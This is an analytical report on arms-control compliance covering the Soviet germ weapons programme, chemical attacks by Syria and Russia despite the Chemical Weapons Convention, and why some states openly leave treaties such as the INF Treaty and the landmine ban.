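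The 2012 history calls the deception "a horrendous mistake" and suggests that it may have reinforced a Soviet belief that the Americans had never stopped their own programme. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) reported the book's more specific claim that Soviet officials seem to have produced more of an anthrax weapon because they wrongly thought the United States was doing the same. Two years later Leitenberg, who co-wrote the book, testified that the deception did not affect the decision to violate the convention.

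His reasons were that the Central Committee papers from 1986 to 1992 never mention the American messages and that Soviet intelligence could never locate the supposed American programme. His interviews with former Politburo staff, diplomats and senior scientists had led him to the same conclusion. According to the CISSM slides, no informant had ever heard of the messages, and no surviving account of the scientists' memorandum mentions the deception.

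The absence of intelligence reports from the papers is weak evidence, because the papers were written at least 15 years after the decision and most of the scientists would not have seen such reports. Their absence from accounts of the memorandum is stronger evidence, since an appeal for money to match the Americans would naturally have cited them, though these accounts are second-hand.

The book and the testimony can both be right, because a false report can strengthen a belief without deciding the policy. Smirnov also had other material to use. In 1970 an American military journal ran a lead article on weapons that might affect only certain ethnic groups. Zilinskas thinks Soviet officers would have taken it for official policy, because such an article would have needed approval in their own country. The deception probably gave advocates of the programme another argument for what they already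 wanted. Only the General Staff's files could show whether it changed anyone's mind.

Soviet leaders may also have seen Nixon's decision to end the American programme as an opportunity. The CISSM slides list among the Soviet motives the chance to gain an advantage that nobody else had. Brezhnev reportedly told the Politburo in 1971 that better relations with the West would be temporary and that massive military programmes would continue, so that by the mid-1980s the country could seek "the upper hand". Zilinskas believes that top intelligence officials must have known the Americans had closed their programme, though they may not have told the generals and scientists.

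Fear probably motivated people lower down, who heard only the KGB's version, while ambition motivated those nearer the top. American restraint did not reduce either motive. In August 1972 four Soviet officials, led by the health minister, toured former American germ weapons laboratories that were being converted into cancer research centres, and the minister complained that the visit was superficial.

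### How the secret programme worked

A secret order in 1971 created Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories disguised as a civilian drug and biotechnology enterprise. It answered to the 15th Directorate, a new department of the General Staff under Smirnov. The defence ministry kept its own germ weapons institutes, and the ministries of agriculture and health ran others. Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 research, development and production sites, plus a test range on an island in the Aral Sea. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, counts five military sites and nearly 50 under civilian cover. *Nuclear blindness*, a review of the Soviet and Iraqi programmes, puts the cost of Biopreparat's first 15 years at 1.5 billion roubles or more, a modest sum compared with nuclear research.

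The programme used different cover stories for outsiders and employees. Outsiders were told that the institutes did civilian work, and about 15 per cent of the work was civilian. Many employees were told that their institute was developing defences against germ attack, which the convention allows. Only a few had the special clearance for offensive work; at Vector, a large institute, 30 of the 4,200 people had it. Domaradskij thought that even a novice must have guessed the real purpose. Scientists at the military institutes knew about the convention, but those at Biopreparat said that nobody had told them. When the convention took effect in 1975, the newspaper *Pravda* reported this but did not print the articles that stated the ban.

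Dual use made the cover possible and kept the time needed to start wartime production short. At least seven or eight standby plants could together begin making thousands of tonnes of agent within a year of an order. The Soviet military therefore did not need to stockpile its entire wartime supply, which an informer or an accident might have revealed.

By 1990 the programme had fully tested 13 agents with their delivery systems, but its stockpile still contained only older, genetically unmodified strains. The modern biology that Ovchinnikov had promised was ready only as the Soviet state was collapsing.

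### Sverdlovsk, a defector and the denials

In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and drifted over part of the city and six villages, killing dozens of people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. The Carter and Reagan administrations sent six or seven protests, and the Soviet foreign ministry replied that the Americans were harming the Biological Weapons Convention and détente. Neither the accident nor the protests ended Soviet work on anthrax. The military moved production to Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, and *The History of Anthrax Weaponization in the Soviet Union* describes anthrax as a preferred weapon that the country mass-produced after 1979.

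American intelligence on the programme was thin throughout this period. The first pressure to cut back came from the coming ban on chemical weapons, which would bring foreign inspectors to Soviet sites. Because of this, the Politburo was discussing "Special Problems", the term used in its papers, by November 1986. It planned to destroy the germ stockpiles within 18 months but keep the research. The defence ministry and Biopreparat won repeated extensions, and destruction apparently began only in late 1989.

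Pasechnik defected to Britain in October 1989 and described the whole system. (Zilinskas dates this to March, but Leitenberg and the internal Soviet documents collected by the journalist David Hoffman fit October.) *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman 2010) summarises those documents, which record a quarrel in Moscow that winter. The foreign ministry suggested telling the West that it was investigating Sverdlovsk and offering to exchange some information. The defence minister, Dmitri Yazov, objected that this would contradict everything the country had said. The foreign ministry gave way within a day.

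On 14 May 1990 the British and American ambassadors delivered a joint protest. Leitenberg testified that this happened in mid-March, but notes taken by the Soviet official who received the protest support Hoffman's date of 14 May. On 15 May Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member in charge of military industry, sent Mikhail Gorbachev an account of the programme that was selective and in places false. When Kanatjan Alibekov, Biopreparat's deputy director, brought the official reply to the foreign ministry, a deputy minister said he knew that "none of what is written here is true".

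British and American leaders and diplomats raised the matter as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991. Gorbachev denied that the programme existed. Leitenberg is certain from the Politburo papers that he knew it did, while Hoffman finds his role before Zaikov's letter unclear. Gorbachev must have known about the programme at least after that letter.

Gorbachev protected this programme even while he was giving up tanks and missiles by the thousand. Leitenberg argues that he was too weak to fight the military over it. He was losing Eastern Europe, the Baltic republics wanted independence, food was short, and in his last year he depended on the army and the KGB. The American and British governments did not want to weaken him further, so they kept their protests private. Admitting the programme existed would also have exposed 15 years of false statements, some of them by his own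 government. Leaders of a state that has long cheated in secret are safer stopping quietly than confessing.

Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president, had less to lose by blaming his predecessors. In 1992 he admitted the programme under strong American pressure and ordered it closed. He promised to dismiss the officials who had run it but never did. After more defections, Britain and the United States got Russia to promise access to its military laboratories in a joint statement in September 1992. Russian negotiators then insisted on agreeing definitions and rules for visits first, and asked to see American military medical laboratories abroad in return. The talks ended in 1996 without opening the sites.

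Western aid opened the former Biopreparat institutes, which turned to civilian work. Three defence ministry laboratories remain closed to outsiders, who therefore cannot tell whether the offensive programme ever fully ended. Under Vladimir Putin, the government has gone back to saying that the Soviet programme was purely defensive. The United States still alleged a Russian breach of the ban in its 2025 compliance report.

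### Why the United States gave up the same weapons

The United States faced the same rivalry and had earlier drawn the opposite conclusion from it. In 1946 two advisers told President Harry Truman that the country "must be prepared to wage atomic and biological warfare if necessary". By 1969 it had a well-established programme, a capable biotechnology industry and a military as keen on new technology as the Soviet one. Several of Zilinskas's factors were therefore present in both countries, so they cannot by themselves explain why only the Soviet Union expanded its programme.

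The United States said that germ weapons were not militarily useful, and some Soviet officers agreed, but they lost the argument in Moscow. One likely reason is that scientists such as Ovchinnikov believed they needed a weapon to get research money, while American biologists could get it openly. Alexander Baev, a Soviet geneticist and colleague of Ovchinnikov, remembered being struck by news that the US Congress had granted ten million dollars for genetics research in 1971.

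Nixon's government also decided in public. It let the press watch the destruction of the stocks and found other work for the laboratories, so reversing the policy in secret would have been hard. In Moscow the Politburo left weapons decisions largely to the defence ministry, and no legislature or newspaper could ask about them. Open government does not guarantee control, however. The FBI's false messages contradicted the president's policy for more than a year before the National Security Council heard of them.

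The American decision is poor evidence that the convention restrained anybody, because it came more than two years before the treaty opened for signature. It fits the selection problem well, since the United States helped to write a ban on weapons it had already given up. The Soviet Union signed while planning to keep its own biological weapons.

South Africa ran a much smaller secret programme while belonging to the same treaty. In 1981 its army started Project Coast, a chemical and biological weapons programme led by a military doctor, Wouter Basson. The official purpose was defence against chemical attack by Soviet-backed forces in Angola, but in 1998 the country's Truth and Reconciliation Commission heard that the project's scientists had also prepared poisons for killing opponents of apartheid. Project Coast combined competitive pressure with regime survival pressure, and as in the Soviet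 Union, front companies that looked like ordinary laboratories hid the work. The government shut the project down in the early 1990s, after Cuban troops left Angola and while it was negotiating the end of white rule.

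## Why have members of the Chemical Weapons Convention used chemicals in war?

The Chemical Weapons Convention has inspectors, unlike the germ weapons treaty that the Soviet Union secretly broke, and almost every state belongs to it. Some members have still used chemicals in war. Syria did so hundreds of times in a civil war that its government came close to losing, and Russia has done so in its invasion of Ukraine. Both governments relied mostly on chemicals that also have lawful uses, and both denied using chemical weapons.

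### How Syria came to join

President Hafez al-Assad started Syria's chemical weapons programme in the 1970s to deter Israel, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Erosion of the Norm of Using Chemical Weapons*. His son Bashar inherited the presidency and the weapons in 2000. Protests against Bashar's rule grew into a civil war in 2011. In August 2012, President Barack Obama said that using chemical weapons would cross a "red line" for the United States. The first attack that researchers have substantiated came four months later, in Homs.

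Syria had not yet joined the Chemical Weapons Convention when its government carried out the early gas attacks. It belonged to the Geneva Protocol, but if that treaty binds members only toward one another, it did not protect the rebels. The attacks are therefore clearer breaches of the customary ban on gas, which most governments think also applies in civil wars, than of any promise Syria had made.

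On 21 August 2013 Syrian government forces fired rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin into Ghouta, a rebel-held area outside Damascus. Estimates of the dead range from several hundred to more than 1,400. The government blamed the rebels. But *Nowhere to Hide* (Schneider and Lütkefend, 2019), a study for the Global Public Policy Institute (GPPi) in Berlin, notes that government forces used the same type of home-made rocket, in explosive and chemical versions, before and after that night.

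Quillen (2026), in *Coercing Syria on Chemical Weapons*, reviews a book of the same title that tries to explain why Obama's red line on chemical weapons in Syria failed. In it, Matthew Moran, Wyn Bowen and Jeffrey Knopf argue that Obama threatened Assad over gas while also calling for his removal, so not using gas would not have kept Assad in power. Assad feared a rebel advance on Damascus more than an American air strike. He also knew that the Libyan leader Muammar Qaddafi had given up his unconventional weapons and that NATO had still helped rebels overthrow him.

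After the Ghouta attack, the United States prepared to strike Syria. According to Middlebury, an American college, this alarmed Russia more than Assad, because Syria was Russia's last real ally in the Middle East. Russia brokered a deal in which Syria would give up its chemical weapons and the United States would not strike. Syria joined the convention on 14 October 2013, and by the following August foreign ships and factories had destroyed the roughly 1,300 tonnes of chemicals it had declared.

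States usually join bans they already mean to keep. But Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention to avoid being bombed, while fighting a war in which it had already found gas useful, so its joining was weak evidence that it intended to comply.

### What Syria kept

In January 2016 the OPCW confirmed that all the chemical weapons Syria had declared had been destroyed. Fifteen months later a government aircraft dropped sarin on the town of Khan Shaykhoun and killed more than 80 people. Syria had either hidden some of its stock or made more.

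Most later attacks did not need a hidden stock because they used chlorine. Syria did not have to declare or destroy its chlorine because water companies use the chemical for purification, as the Arms Control Association's *Reinforcing the Global Norm Against Chemical Weapons Use* explains. The convention still prohibits using chlorine as a weapon. Under its general-purpose criterion, any toxic chemical counts as a chemical weapon unless a state holds it for a permitted purpose, in types and quantities that fit that purpose.

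Large-scale chlorine attacks began in Syria in spring 2014, while its declared chemical weapons were still leaving the country. Government engineers first packed industrial gas vessels inside metal drums, which helicopter crews rolled out the back. The engineers later mounted a single factory canister, holding about 71 kilograms of liquid chlorine, in a steel cradle with tail fins and small wheels.

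### Counting the attacks

Schneider and Lütkefend collected 498 reports of chemical attacks in Syria between December 2012 and April 2018 and accepted 336 of them. Each accepted report had at least one highly reliable source or two independent secondary sources, and higher grades of confidence required more. They attributed about 98 per cent of the accepted attacks to the government and the rest to the Islamic State group. Chlorine accounted for 89 per cent. By May 2020 the team at the Global Public Policy Institute (GPPi) had reviewed 519 reports and accepted 349.

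The study's main sources were Syrian medical, rescue and human rights groups, many of which worked in opposition areas and had reason to blame the government. Reports accepted at the lowest grade fall well short of proof. But the authors think their total is probably too low. In the first years of the war, doctors had little training in recognising gas injuries, and reports were patchy. The study found that about 90 per cent of attacks came after Ghouta, but part of that increase may reflect better reporting.

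International investigators examined far fewer cases. In 2015 the UN Security Council created the Joint Investigative Mechanism, a UN–OPCW team with the power to name those responsible. It blamed the Syrian government for three chlorine attacks in 2014 and 2015 and for the sarin attack at Khan Shaykhoun, and the Islamic State for using mustard gas. Russia then vetoed its renewal, and its mandate ended in November 2017. The following June, members of the convention gave the OPCW its own power to identify perpetrators. In April 2020 the OPCW's new team attributed three attacks on the town of Latamenah in March 2017, two with sarin and one with chlorine, to Assad's forces. The Washington Institute noted that this was the first time the OPCW had directly attributed attacks itself. Later reports blamed the government for chlorine attacks on the towns of Saraqeb and Douma in 2018.

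These findings cannot confirm GPPi's total, but they support its main conclusion that the government was responsible for most of the attacks. The convention's members suspended Syria's voting rights in April 2021.

### Why gas villages behind the front?

Chlorine killed relatively few people. Medical workers and rescuers in opposition areas counted 188 deaths caused directly by it and more than 5,000 injuries. The canisters were also too inaccurate to support troops, because pilots flew at 3,000 metres or higher to avoid missiles and the canisters took about 30 seconds to fall.

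Schneider and Lütkefend argue that the government used gas to punish civilians for living under rebel rule. Explosive bombs drove families into basements, and chlorine, which is heavier than air, sank in after them. In their view, the government wanted to make life in rebel areas unbearable so that people would flee or press the rebels to surrender.

Their best evidence comes from Idlib province in 2015. Between March and June, rebels drove the army out of most of the province and trapped up to 150 government fighters in a hospital complex. In that period the government carried out 58 chlorine attacks, only three of which hit contested places. Most of the others struck rebel towns, some five or six settlements behind the front. Poor aim could explain a canister landing a few streets from its target, but not repeated attacks on remote mountain villages while the army was in retreat.

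The pattern was different around Damascus, where the study records 123 of the 336 attacks. Most involved short-range rockets or mortar rounds, and crews often aimed them at the rebels' trenches and tunnels. According to War on the Rocks, an American defence website, gas was appealing because it could reach tunnels that artillery and unguided bombs could not. So the government seems to have used chemicals both to terrorise civilians and to make up for its weak army, with the balance varying by region.

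It is harder to show that gas achieved much on its own. In a survey that Schneider and Lütkefend cite, up to 71 per cent of refugees from neighbourhoods that had suffered violence and loss were willing to accept a compromise with the government, compared with 35 per cent of those from untouched areas. But most of that violence involved conventional weapons. During the 2018 offensive on Eastern Ghouta, local rescuers counted more than 23,000 projectiles and 19 chlorine attacks.

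The last of these attacks hit Douma on 7 April 2018 and killed at least 43 people. The town's rebels agreed to surrender the next day, and residents told the researchers that fear of more gas had added to the pressure. But Douma had also been under siege for years and was short of food, water and medical care, so it might have surrendered soon anyway.

### Did Assad use gas when his rule was in danger?

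In 2013 Gregory Koblentz proposed a theory of regime security to explain why authoritarian governments acquire and use chemical and biological weapons. According to the abstract in Pandora Report's *Koblentz on Viral Warfare, Cyber Security, Chem/Bio, and Nuclear Weapons Accidents* (2013), coups, insurgencies and domestic rivals matter in addition to the foreign threats that earlier research had stressed. His main cases were South Africa and Iraq, and he thought Syria showed why the subject was urgent.

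If the theory also explains the timing of attacks, they should cluster when the government is in the most danger. The table shows the government's position in the war during each main episode.

| Period | The government's position | Chemical attacks |
|---|---|---|
| December 2012 | Had lost large areas and was fighting for Homs | First substantiated attack |
| August 2013 | Rebels held suburbs of the capital | Sarin at Ghouta |
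| Spring 2014 | A rebel offensive threatened the main road from Damascus to Aleppo | At least 43 chlorine attacks in three months |
| March to June 2015 | Losing most of Idlib province | 58 chlorine attacks |
| 2016 | On the offensive in Aleppo with Russian air support | Another peak in attacks |
| March and April 2017 | Stronger overall, but facing a rebel offensive near Hama | Sarin at Latamenah and Khan Shaykhoun |
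| Early 2018 | Crushing the last large rebel enclave near Damascus | 19 chlorine attacks in Eastern Ghouta |
| December 2024 | Collapsing within two weeks | None known |

The theory fits the first four episodes well. It fits Aleppo and Eastern Ghouta less well because the government was winning by then, although it was still fighting opponents who wanted to overthrow it. The threat to the regime's survival seems to explain the Assad government's willingness to use gas better than it explains the timing of the attacks. Once gas attacks had become routine, commanders also used them to finish sieges faster.

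Assad's fall in December 2024 is a more serious problem for the theory. Rebels advanced from the north-west to Damascus in less than two weeks, and Assad fled to Russia without using gas. Moran, Bowen and Knopf think his army was too weak and fell apart too fast to respond. Quillen accepts that American threats probably played no part, but asks why Assad did not at least try to use gas if survival was his main motive. Quillen also notes that the book's argument sometimes looks circular, since its evidence that Assad felt threatened seems to be that he used sarin.

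The rebel offensives of 2014 and 2015 lasted for months, which gave the Syrian government time to organise helicopters, crews and canisters. In 2024 it had days, and its soldiers were deserting. Assad could also flee. A leader who can escape to a friendly country may have less reason to order a last atrocity, and his officers may have less reason to carry it out. German officers in 1945 may also have had less reason to carry out such an order, because they expected to surrender within weeks.

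### Russia's protection and the American strikes

Russia protected Assad's government in several ways. In 2013 it helped bring Syria into the convention, which averted American strikes. In 2015 it sent its air force, and at the UN it used its veto to block penalties and end the Joint Investigative Mechanism. Russian military advisers also worked inside some of the Syrian units that dropped chlorine, so Schneider and Lütkefend urged Western planners to avoid striking those units directly and to warn Russia before any attack.

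*Rigid Structures, Evolving Threat*, a paper from the American think tank CSIS, reports that Syria, Russia and their supporters also spread false accounts of who had attacked whom and tried to discredit witnesses and rescuers. This made it harder for outsiders to agree on the facts.

Western governments were cautious about confronting Assad, and chlorine attacks in 2014 led mostly to investigations. The Century Foundation, an American think tank that studied the aftermath of Khan Shaykhoun, thinks some of them feared that a major clash would end the OPCW's access to Syria. They preferred flawed inspections to none, so inspections meant to restrain Assad also gave his opponents a reason not to confront him.

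The United States attacked Syria over chemical weapons twice. On 7 April 2017, three days after the sarin attack on Khan Shaykhoun, it fired missiles at the Shayrat air base. A year later, after the chemical attack on Douma, the United States, Britain and France struck a research centre and two storage sites. The Arms Control Association's *What You Need to Know About Chemical Weapons Use in Syria* notes that both rounds of strikes were meant to deter further use, not to destroy Assad's ability to use chemicals, and criticises such one-off strikes as risky and ineffective.

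The strikes seem to have had some effect. Schneider and Lütkefend recorded no sarin attacks after the first strike, although chlorine attacks continued. They recorded no chlorine attacks between the second strike and early 2019. Assad's government may have learned that sarin attacks would provoke missile strikes, and kept using chlorine until Douma showed that chlorine could provoke them too. The lull after the second strike is harder to interpret, because by then the government had retaken most of the areas it had been gassing.

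CSIS suggests that punishment came so late because small attacks brought the government benefits that added up over years, while foreign governments weighed each response against the latest attack alone. An attack that killed two people in a village rarely seemed to justify a war, even when many similar attacks had come before it.

### After Assad's fall

The new Syrian government promised to work with the OPCW, whose director-general visited Damascus in February 2025. The organisation estimated that more than 100 sites might have been linked to the old chemical weapons programme, far more than Assad's government had declared. Inspectors began visiting sites the next month, and by late 2025 they had been to about twenty undeclared ones. They collected documents and interviewed people who had worked in the programme.

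Not every suspected site will have held weapons, and Israeli air strikes had damaged some of them before inspectors arrived. Still, the estimate strengthens the view that Syria's 2013 declaration left out much more than a few overlooked stores. Inspectors could look for the rest only after the government fell, much as defeat in war opened Iraq to inspection after 1991.

### Tear gas in Ukraine's trenches

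Russia is a different kind of violator. It finished destroying its nearly 40,000 tonnes of declared chemical weapons in 2017, under international inspection. No rebels threaten its government, and it has a seat on the UN Security Council, so it doesn't need another state to protect it. In Ukraine it has mainly faced pressure on the battlefield, where much of the front has been nearly static since late 2022 and infantry shelter from drones and artillery in dugouts.

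Investigators have confirmed the use of one chemical, a tear gas called CS. Police use it lawfully, and the convention lets members keep it for riot control but bans its use "as a method of warfare". Soldiers throw or drop gas grenades into a shelter, and when the people inside come out to breathe, other soldiers or drones attack them with ordinary weapons. *Over 30 countries demand Russia stop using chemical agents as weapons* (Fenbert, 2026) compares this tactic to the First World War.

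Tear gas rarely kills in the open, but it can help to kill soldiers in a trench, which is the main military reason for banning it in war. A second reason is the risk of escalation, since soldiers under a gas attack can't tell at once whether they are breathing tear gas or something worse. In the First World War, armies used irritants in 1914 and chlorine in 1915.

The other chemical at issue is chloropicrin, which armies used as a choking agent in the First World War and farmers now use to fumigate soil. In May 2024 the US State Department said that Russia had used it against Ukrainian troops. In July 2025 the Dutch and German intelligence services reported that Russian use of chloropicrin and tear gas was widespread and increasing. The head of Dutch military intelligence said this use was part of a large-scale programme, not improvisation at the front. If he is right, people well above the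 soldiers who throw the grenades are also responsible.

These findings come from governments that support Ukraine, and the services have published little of their evidence. Ukraine had by then linked at least three deaths directly to the chemicals, a very small number compared with the war's other losses.

### What the OPCW has confirmed

In July 2024 Ukraine told the OPCW's Executive Council that Russia had used hazardous chemicals more than 3,000 times between February 2023 and June 2024, according to the Arms Control Association. By November 2026 Ukraine's count had reached 14,000, according to Fenbert. If the two totals measure the same thing, the monthly rate has roughly doubled. Some of the rise may come from better detection, because in 2024 the OPCW gave Ukraine 70 gas detectors and trained Ukrainian specialists to use them.

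The OPCW has checked only a few of these cases. In November 2024 it reported on an incident on 20 September near the village of Illinka, in the Dnipropetrovsk region. Laboratories it had chosen found CS in a grenade and in soil from a trench. In February 2025 it reported on three more incidents from October 2024, and every grenade from the dugouts contained CS or related compounds, according to The Moscow Times (2025). Ukraine collected the samples, and OPCW experts examined the records of how it did so. The OPCW did not say in either report who had used the grenades.

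Ukraine then investigated who was responsible in the Illinka case and concluded that Russian troops had used CS while attacking Ukrainian positions. The OPCW circulated the results to all members on 17 November 2026, as Ukrinform's *ОЗХЗ на запит України оприлюднила розслідування про застосування військами Росії речовини CS* reported. The OPCW said Ukraine's methods met its technical standards, which does not amount to endorsing the conclusion. On 25 November, 34 countries and the European Union called on Russia to stop and asked the OPCW to help identify the perpetrators.

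Russia denies the charge. Its envoy to the OPCW, Vladimir Tarabrin, claimed that the 79-page report relied on a fabricated post from a defunct Telegram channel (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine’s own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack*). He also accuses Ukraine of using chloropicrin and tear gas (RIA Novosti, 2026, *Россия передает ОЗХО данные о применении ВСУ химикатов, рассказал постпред*). Ukraine told the OPCW's Executive Council that its forces have not used riot-control agents in the war and do not hold any, including the two types of gas grenade found at the front (Ukraine, 2025).

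The evidence against Russia is much stronger than the evidence Russia has offered against Ukraine. Several governments have concluded from their own intelligence that Russia used chemicals, and laboratories have confirmed tear gas in Ukraine's samples. Ukraine would also risk a lot for little gain by using it, because it depends on weapons from the countries that lead the condemnation. But a Ukrainian unit could still have used tear gas without orders, and the laboratory results alone don't show which army used it.

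Russia has faced diplomatic consequences. In November 2026 it received 46 votes and failed for the fourth time in a row to win a seat on the OPCW's Executive Council, according to UNN's *росія вчетверте поспіль не потрапила до Виконавчої ради ОЗХЗ* (2026). There is no sign that these consequences have changed how its army fights.

### Why these chemicals make denial easy

Chlorine, CS and chloropicrin have legal uses, so an inspector who finds them in a warehouse has usually not found a violation, as they would have with sarin, which nobody needs for farming or cleaning water. Inspectors therefore lose the chance to catch a violation before anyone uses the weapon, and investigators have to prove what happened on a battlefield instead.

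Chlorine attacks are hard to prove because the gas disperses and reacts quickly, and many of its symptoms resemble those caused by dust or smoke. In Syria, doctors sometimes mistook breathing trouble from ordinary bombing for gas poisoning, and a government can use such errors to dismiss real cases. Investigators had stronger evidence when they could recover the munition, since a yellow canister with fins and wheels is hard to explain as an accident at a waterworks.

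The delivery method can be stronger evidence of who carried out a chemical attack than the chemical itself. In Syria only the government and its allies flew helicopters, so a chlorine canister dropped from one pointed to the government. In Ukraine both armies fly small drones over the same trenches, and either could obtain gas grenades. Russia can therefore answer each accusation with a similar one, and a distant government that prefers not to choose sides can treat the two as equally credible.

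Chlorine and tear gas also seldom cause mass deaths like those in Ghouta, so each incident puts little pressure on other governments to act. Syria and Russia could not have used sarin so often without a much stronger response, as the American strike after Khan Shaykhoun suggests. Chlorine was also easier to use as a weapon. Syria's engineers needed little more than industrial canisters and a welding shop, whereas Iraq in the 1980s needed factories, foreign suppliers and years of work to make its gas.

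Russia has also used a banned nerve agent outside war. Britain blamed Russia for poisoning the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter in Salisbury in 2018 with a Novichok, one of a family of agents developed in the Soviet Union and never declared to the OPCW. Russia denied responsibility.

Sudan, also a member of the convention, may be a third case of use in war. In May 2025 the United States said that Sudan's government had used chemical weapons in 2024 during its war with a paramilitary force, and American officials told reporters that the chemical was chlorine. The State Department did not publish its evidence, and Sudan denied the accusation.

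## When do states leave a ban instead of breaking it in secret?

Syria and Russia stayed in the Chemical Weapons Convention and denied using gas. Other states have openly left treaties they no longer wanted. Japan left the naval limits of its day in 1934, and the United States left a missile treaty in 2019. In the summer of 2025 five of Russia's neighbours, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, told the United Nations that they were leaving the treaty on anti-personnel landmines, which are designed to kill or injure people rather than destroy vehicles.

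### How exit clauses work

The 1925 Geneva Protocol has no exit clause, but most later arms treaties set out how a member may leave.

| Agreement | Notice | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 1922 Washington naval treaty | Two years, ending no earlier than 31 December 1936 | One state's notice ended the treaty for all |
| 1972 Biological Weapons Convention | Three months | The state must name "extraordinary events" that threaten its supreme interests |
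| 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | Six months | The same |
| 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention | 90 days | The same |
| 1997 landmine treaty | Six months | Full explanation; no exit during an armed conflict |
| 2008 cluster munition convention | Six months | Full explanation; no exit during an armed conflict |

No court or committee reviews the reasons a state gives for leaving, so these clauses restrain a government mainly by making it act in public and wait. The wait protects other members only if it is long compared with the breakout time, which is how long a state needs to turn a breach into a usable military advantage. Breakout time depends on the weapon, since a battleship takes years to build but a factory can produce simple mines within months.

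Under both the landmine and cluster munition treaties, a state's exit depends on whether it is at war on the day its six-month notice period ends. Lex International (2024), in a briefing on the cluster convention, explains that a state fighting any armed conflict on that day stays bound until the conflict ends. This stops a government from leaving when battlefield pressure is greatest, but it also gives a government that fears invasion a reason to leave early, since it would lose the chance once the invasion began.

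### Japan and the naval limits

The 1922 Washington naval treaty capped the battleship fleets of the United States, Britain and Japan in the ratio 5:5:3 and limited each new battleship to 35,000 tons. Many Japanese officers regarded the ratio as an insult and a danger, because they expected to fight the United States one day. They became the stronger faction in the navy after 1930, when a second treaty limited smaller warships too. Japan demanded equality, did not get it, and gave notice on 29 December 1934 that it would end the treaty. The limits lapsed two years later.

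Japan had already cheated in a small way by declaring its Mogami-class cruisers at 8,500 tons when they weighed well over that. Germany and Italy also understated the weight of their new battleships. Foreign observers could not weigh a ship, so a navy could hide an excess of perhaps a fifth.

The *Yamato*, which Japan began planning in 1934, was too big to build in secret while the treaty limits applied. It displaced about 64,000 tons, nearly twice the 35,000-ton limit, and needed years of work in a large dockyard. Japan laid the keel in November 1937, ten months after the limits had ended. It hid the ship behind rope screens and refused in 1938 to tell the Western powers whether it was building beyond 35,000 tons. This secrecy was lawful because Japan had openly left the treaty, which would have required it to report the size of every new battleship.

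Leaving also freed Japan's rivals from the limits. The United States had far more shipyards and steel, and from 1938 it approved building programmes that Japan could not match. A state that leaves gives up the advantage of cheating in secret, which keeps rivals bound at least until someone finds out. Japan's admirals accepted this because they could not build the ships they wanted without leaving.

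### The missile treaty

The INF Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The two countries destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles by 1991, and the treaty's inspections ended in 2001. From about 2007 Russian leaders complained that China and other states near Russia could still build such missiles.

In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which it later identified as the 9M729. In 2018 American intelligence officials said that Russia had first fired the missile well beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher on land, which the treaty allowed for missiles meant for ships or aircraft. Russia then fired the same missile over shorter distances from a mobile launcher, they said. Each test could look lawful by itself, but together the tests let Russia develop a mobile missile with a banned range. Russia said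 the missile flew no further than 480 kilometres and accused the United States of its own breach, because American missile defence launchers in Romania could also fire cruise missiles.

NATO governments backed the American finding in December 2018. The United States gave notice of withdrawal on 2 February 2019, Russia suspended the treaty the same day, and the treaty ended on 2 August. Sixteen days later the United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile with a range the treaty had banned. The treaty did not prohibit research, so the United States had been able to prepare before it ended, and the six months' notice delayed the test very little.

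If the American account is right, Russia had the usual complaint of states that leave a treaty, that some of its rivals were not bound by it, but it broke the treaty in secret instead. It probably gained from staying in, because open withdrawal would have invited new American missiles into Europe and put the blame on Russia. A modified cruise missile was also much easier to hide than a battleship. The United States needed allies to host any new missiles and Congress to fund them. It also wanted missiles to counter China, which the treaty had never bound.

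### Russia's neighbours leave

The Ottawa Treaty on landmines took effect in 1999. Its members may not use, make, keep or transfer anti-personnel mines, and the treaty allows no reservations. According to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026), 94 countries have finished destroying their stocks, more than 55 million mines in all. The United States, Russia and China never joined.

The first of the recent exits was Lithuania's, from the convention on cluster munitions, which are bombs, shells or rockets that scatter many small bomblets. The dates and reasons in the table come from the governments' own notices, which the United Nations published as *Lithuania* (2024) for cluster munitions and *Estonia*, *Latvia*, *Lithuania*, *Finland* and *Poland* (all 2025) for landmines.

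| State and treaty | Notice given | Exit took effect | Main reasons given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithuania, cluster munitions | 6 September 2024 | 6 March 2025 | It had hoped its neighbours would join, but Russia stayed out and used the weapons in Ukraine |
| Estonia, landmines | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | Russia's war, and a need for freedom of action |
| Latvia, landmines | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | Nothing else could replace mines used with other weapons |
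| Lithuania, landmines | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | Mines would slow an invasion, deter an attacker and wear down its troops |
| Finland, landmines | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 | Readiness for a long, large-scale war |
| Poland, landmines | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 | An enemy could exploit Poland's restraint |

Before these withdrawals, no state had left either treaty. Tomiko Ichikawa, the Japanese diplomat then presiding over the landmine treaty's meetings, noted this about that treaty in June 2025 (Ichikawa (2025), *Statement by the 22MSP President*). The ICRC's *Reneging on cluster munitions ban endangers civilian lives and erodes IHL* called Lithuania's earlier exit from the cluster convention unprecedented. All five governments had joined the landmine treaty between 2003 and 2012, when a Russian invasion seemed remote, so their promises had not been seriously tested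 before 2022.

The withdrawing states described a threat they expected rather than one they were already fighting. Finland's president said that his country faced no immediate military threat but had a long border with Russia, which was outside the treaty (Stubb, *Statement by President of the Republic of Finland Alexander Stubb on withdrawal*). This is competitive pressure, like the fear that helped the Soviet Union's germ weapons programme grow, but Soviet leaders chose to stay in their treaty and cheat.

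The Baltic states and Poland were also open about their plans well before they could act on them. Their defence ministers publicly recommended leaving the treaty in March 2025, and Latvia (2025) told the other members that December that its parliament had voted to leave on 16 April. Lithuania's deputy defence minister said his country would order tens of thousands of anti-personnel mines. LRT (2025), the Lithuanian public broadcaster, cited a Reuters report that Lithuania and Finland would begin making them in 2026, partly to supply Ukraine.

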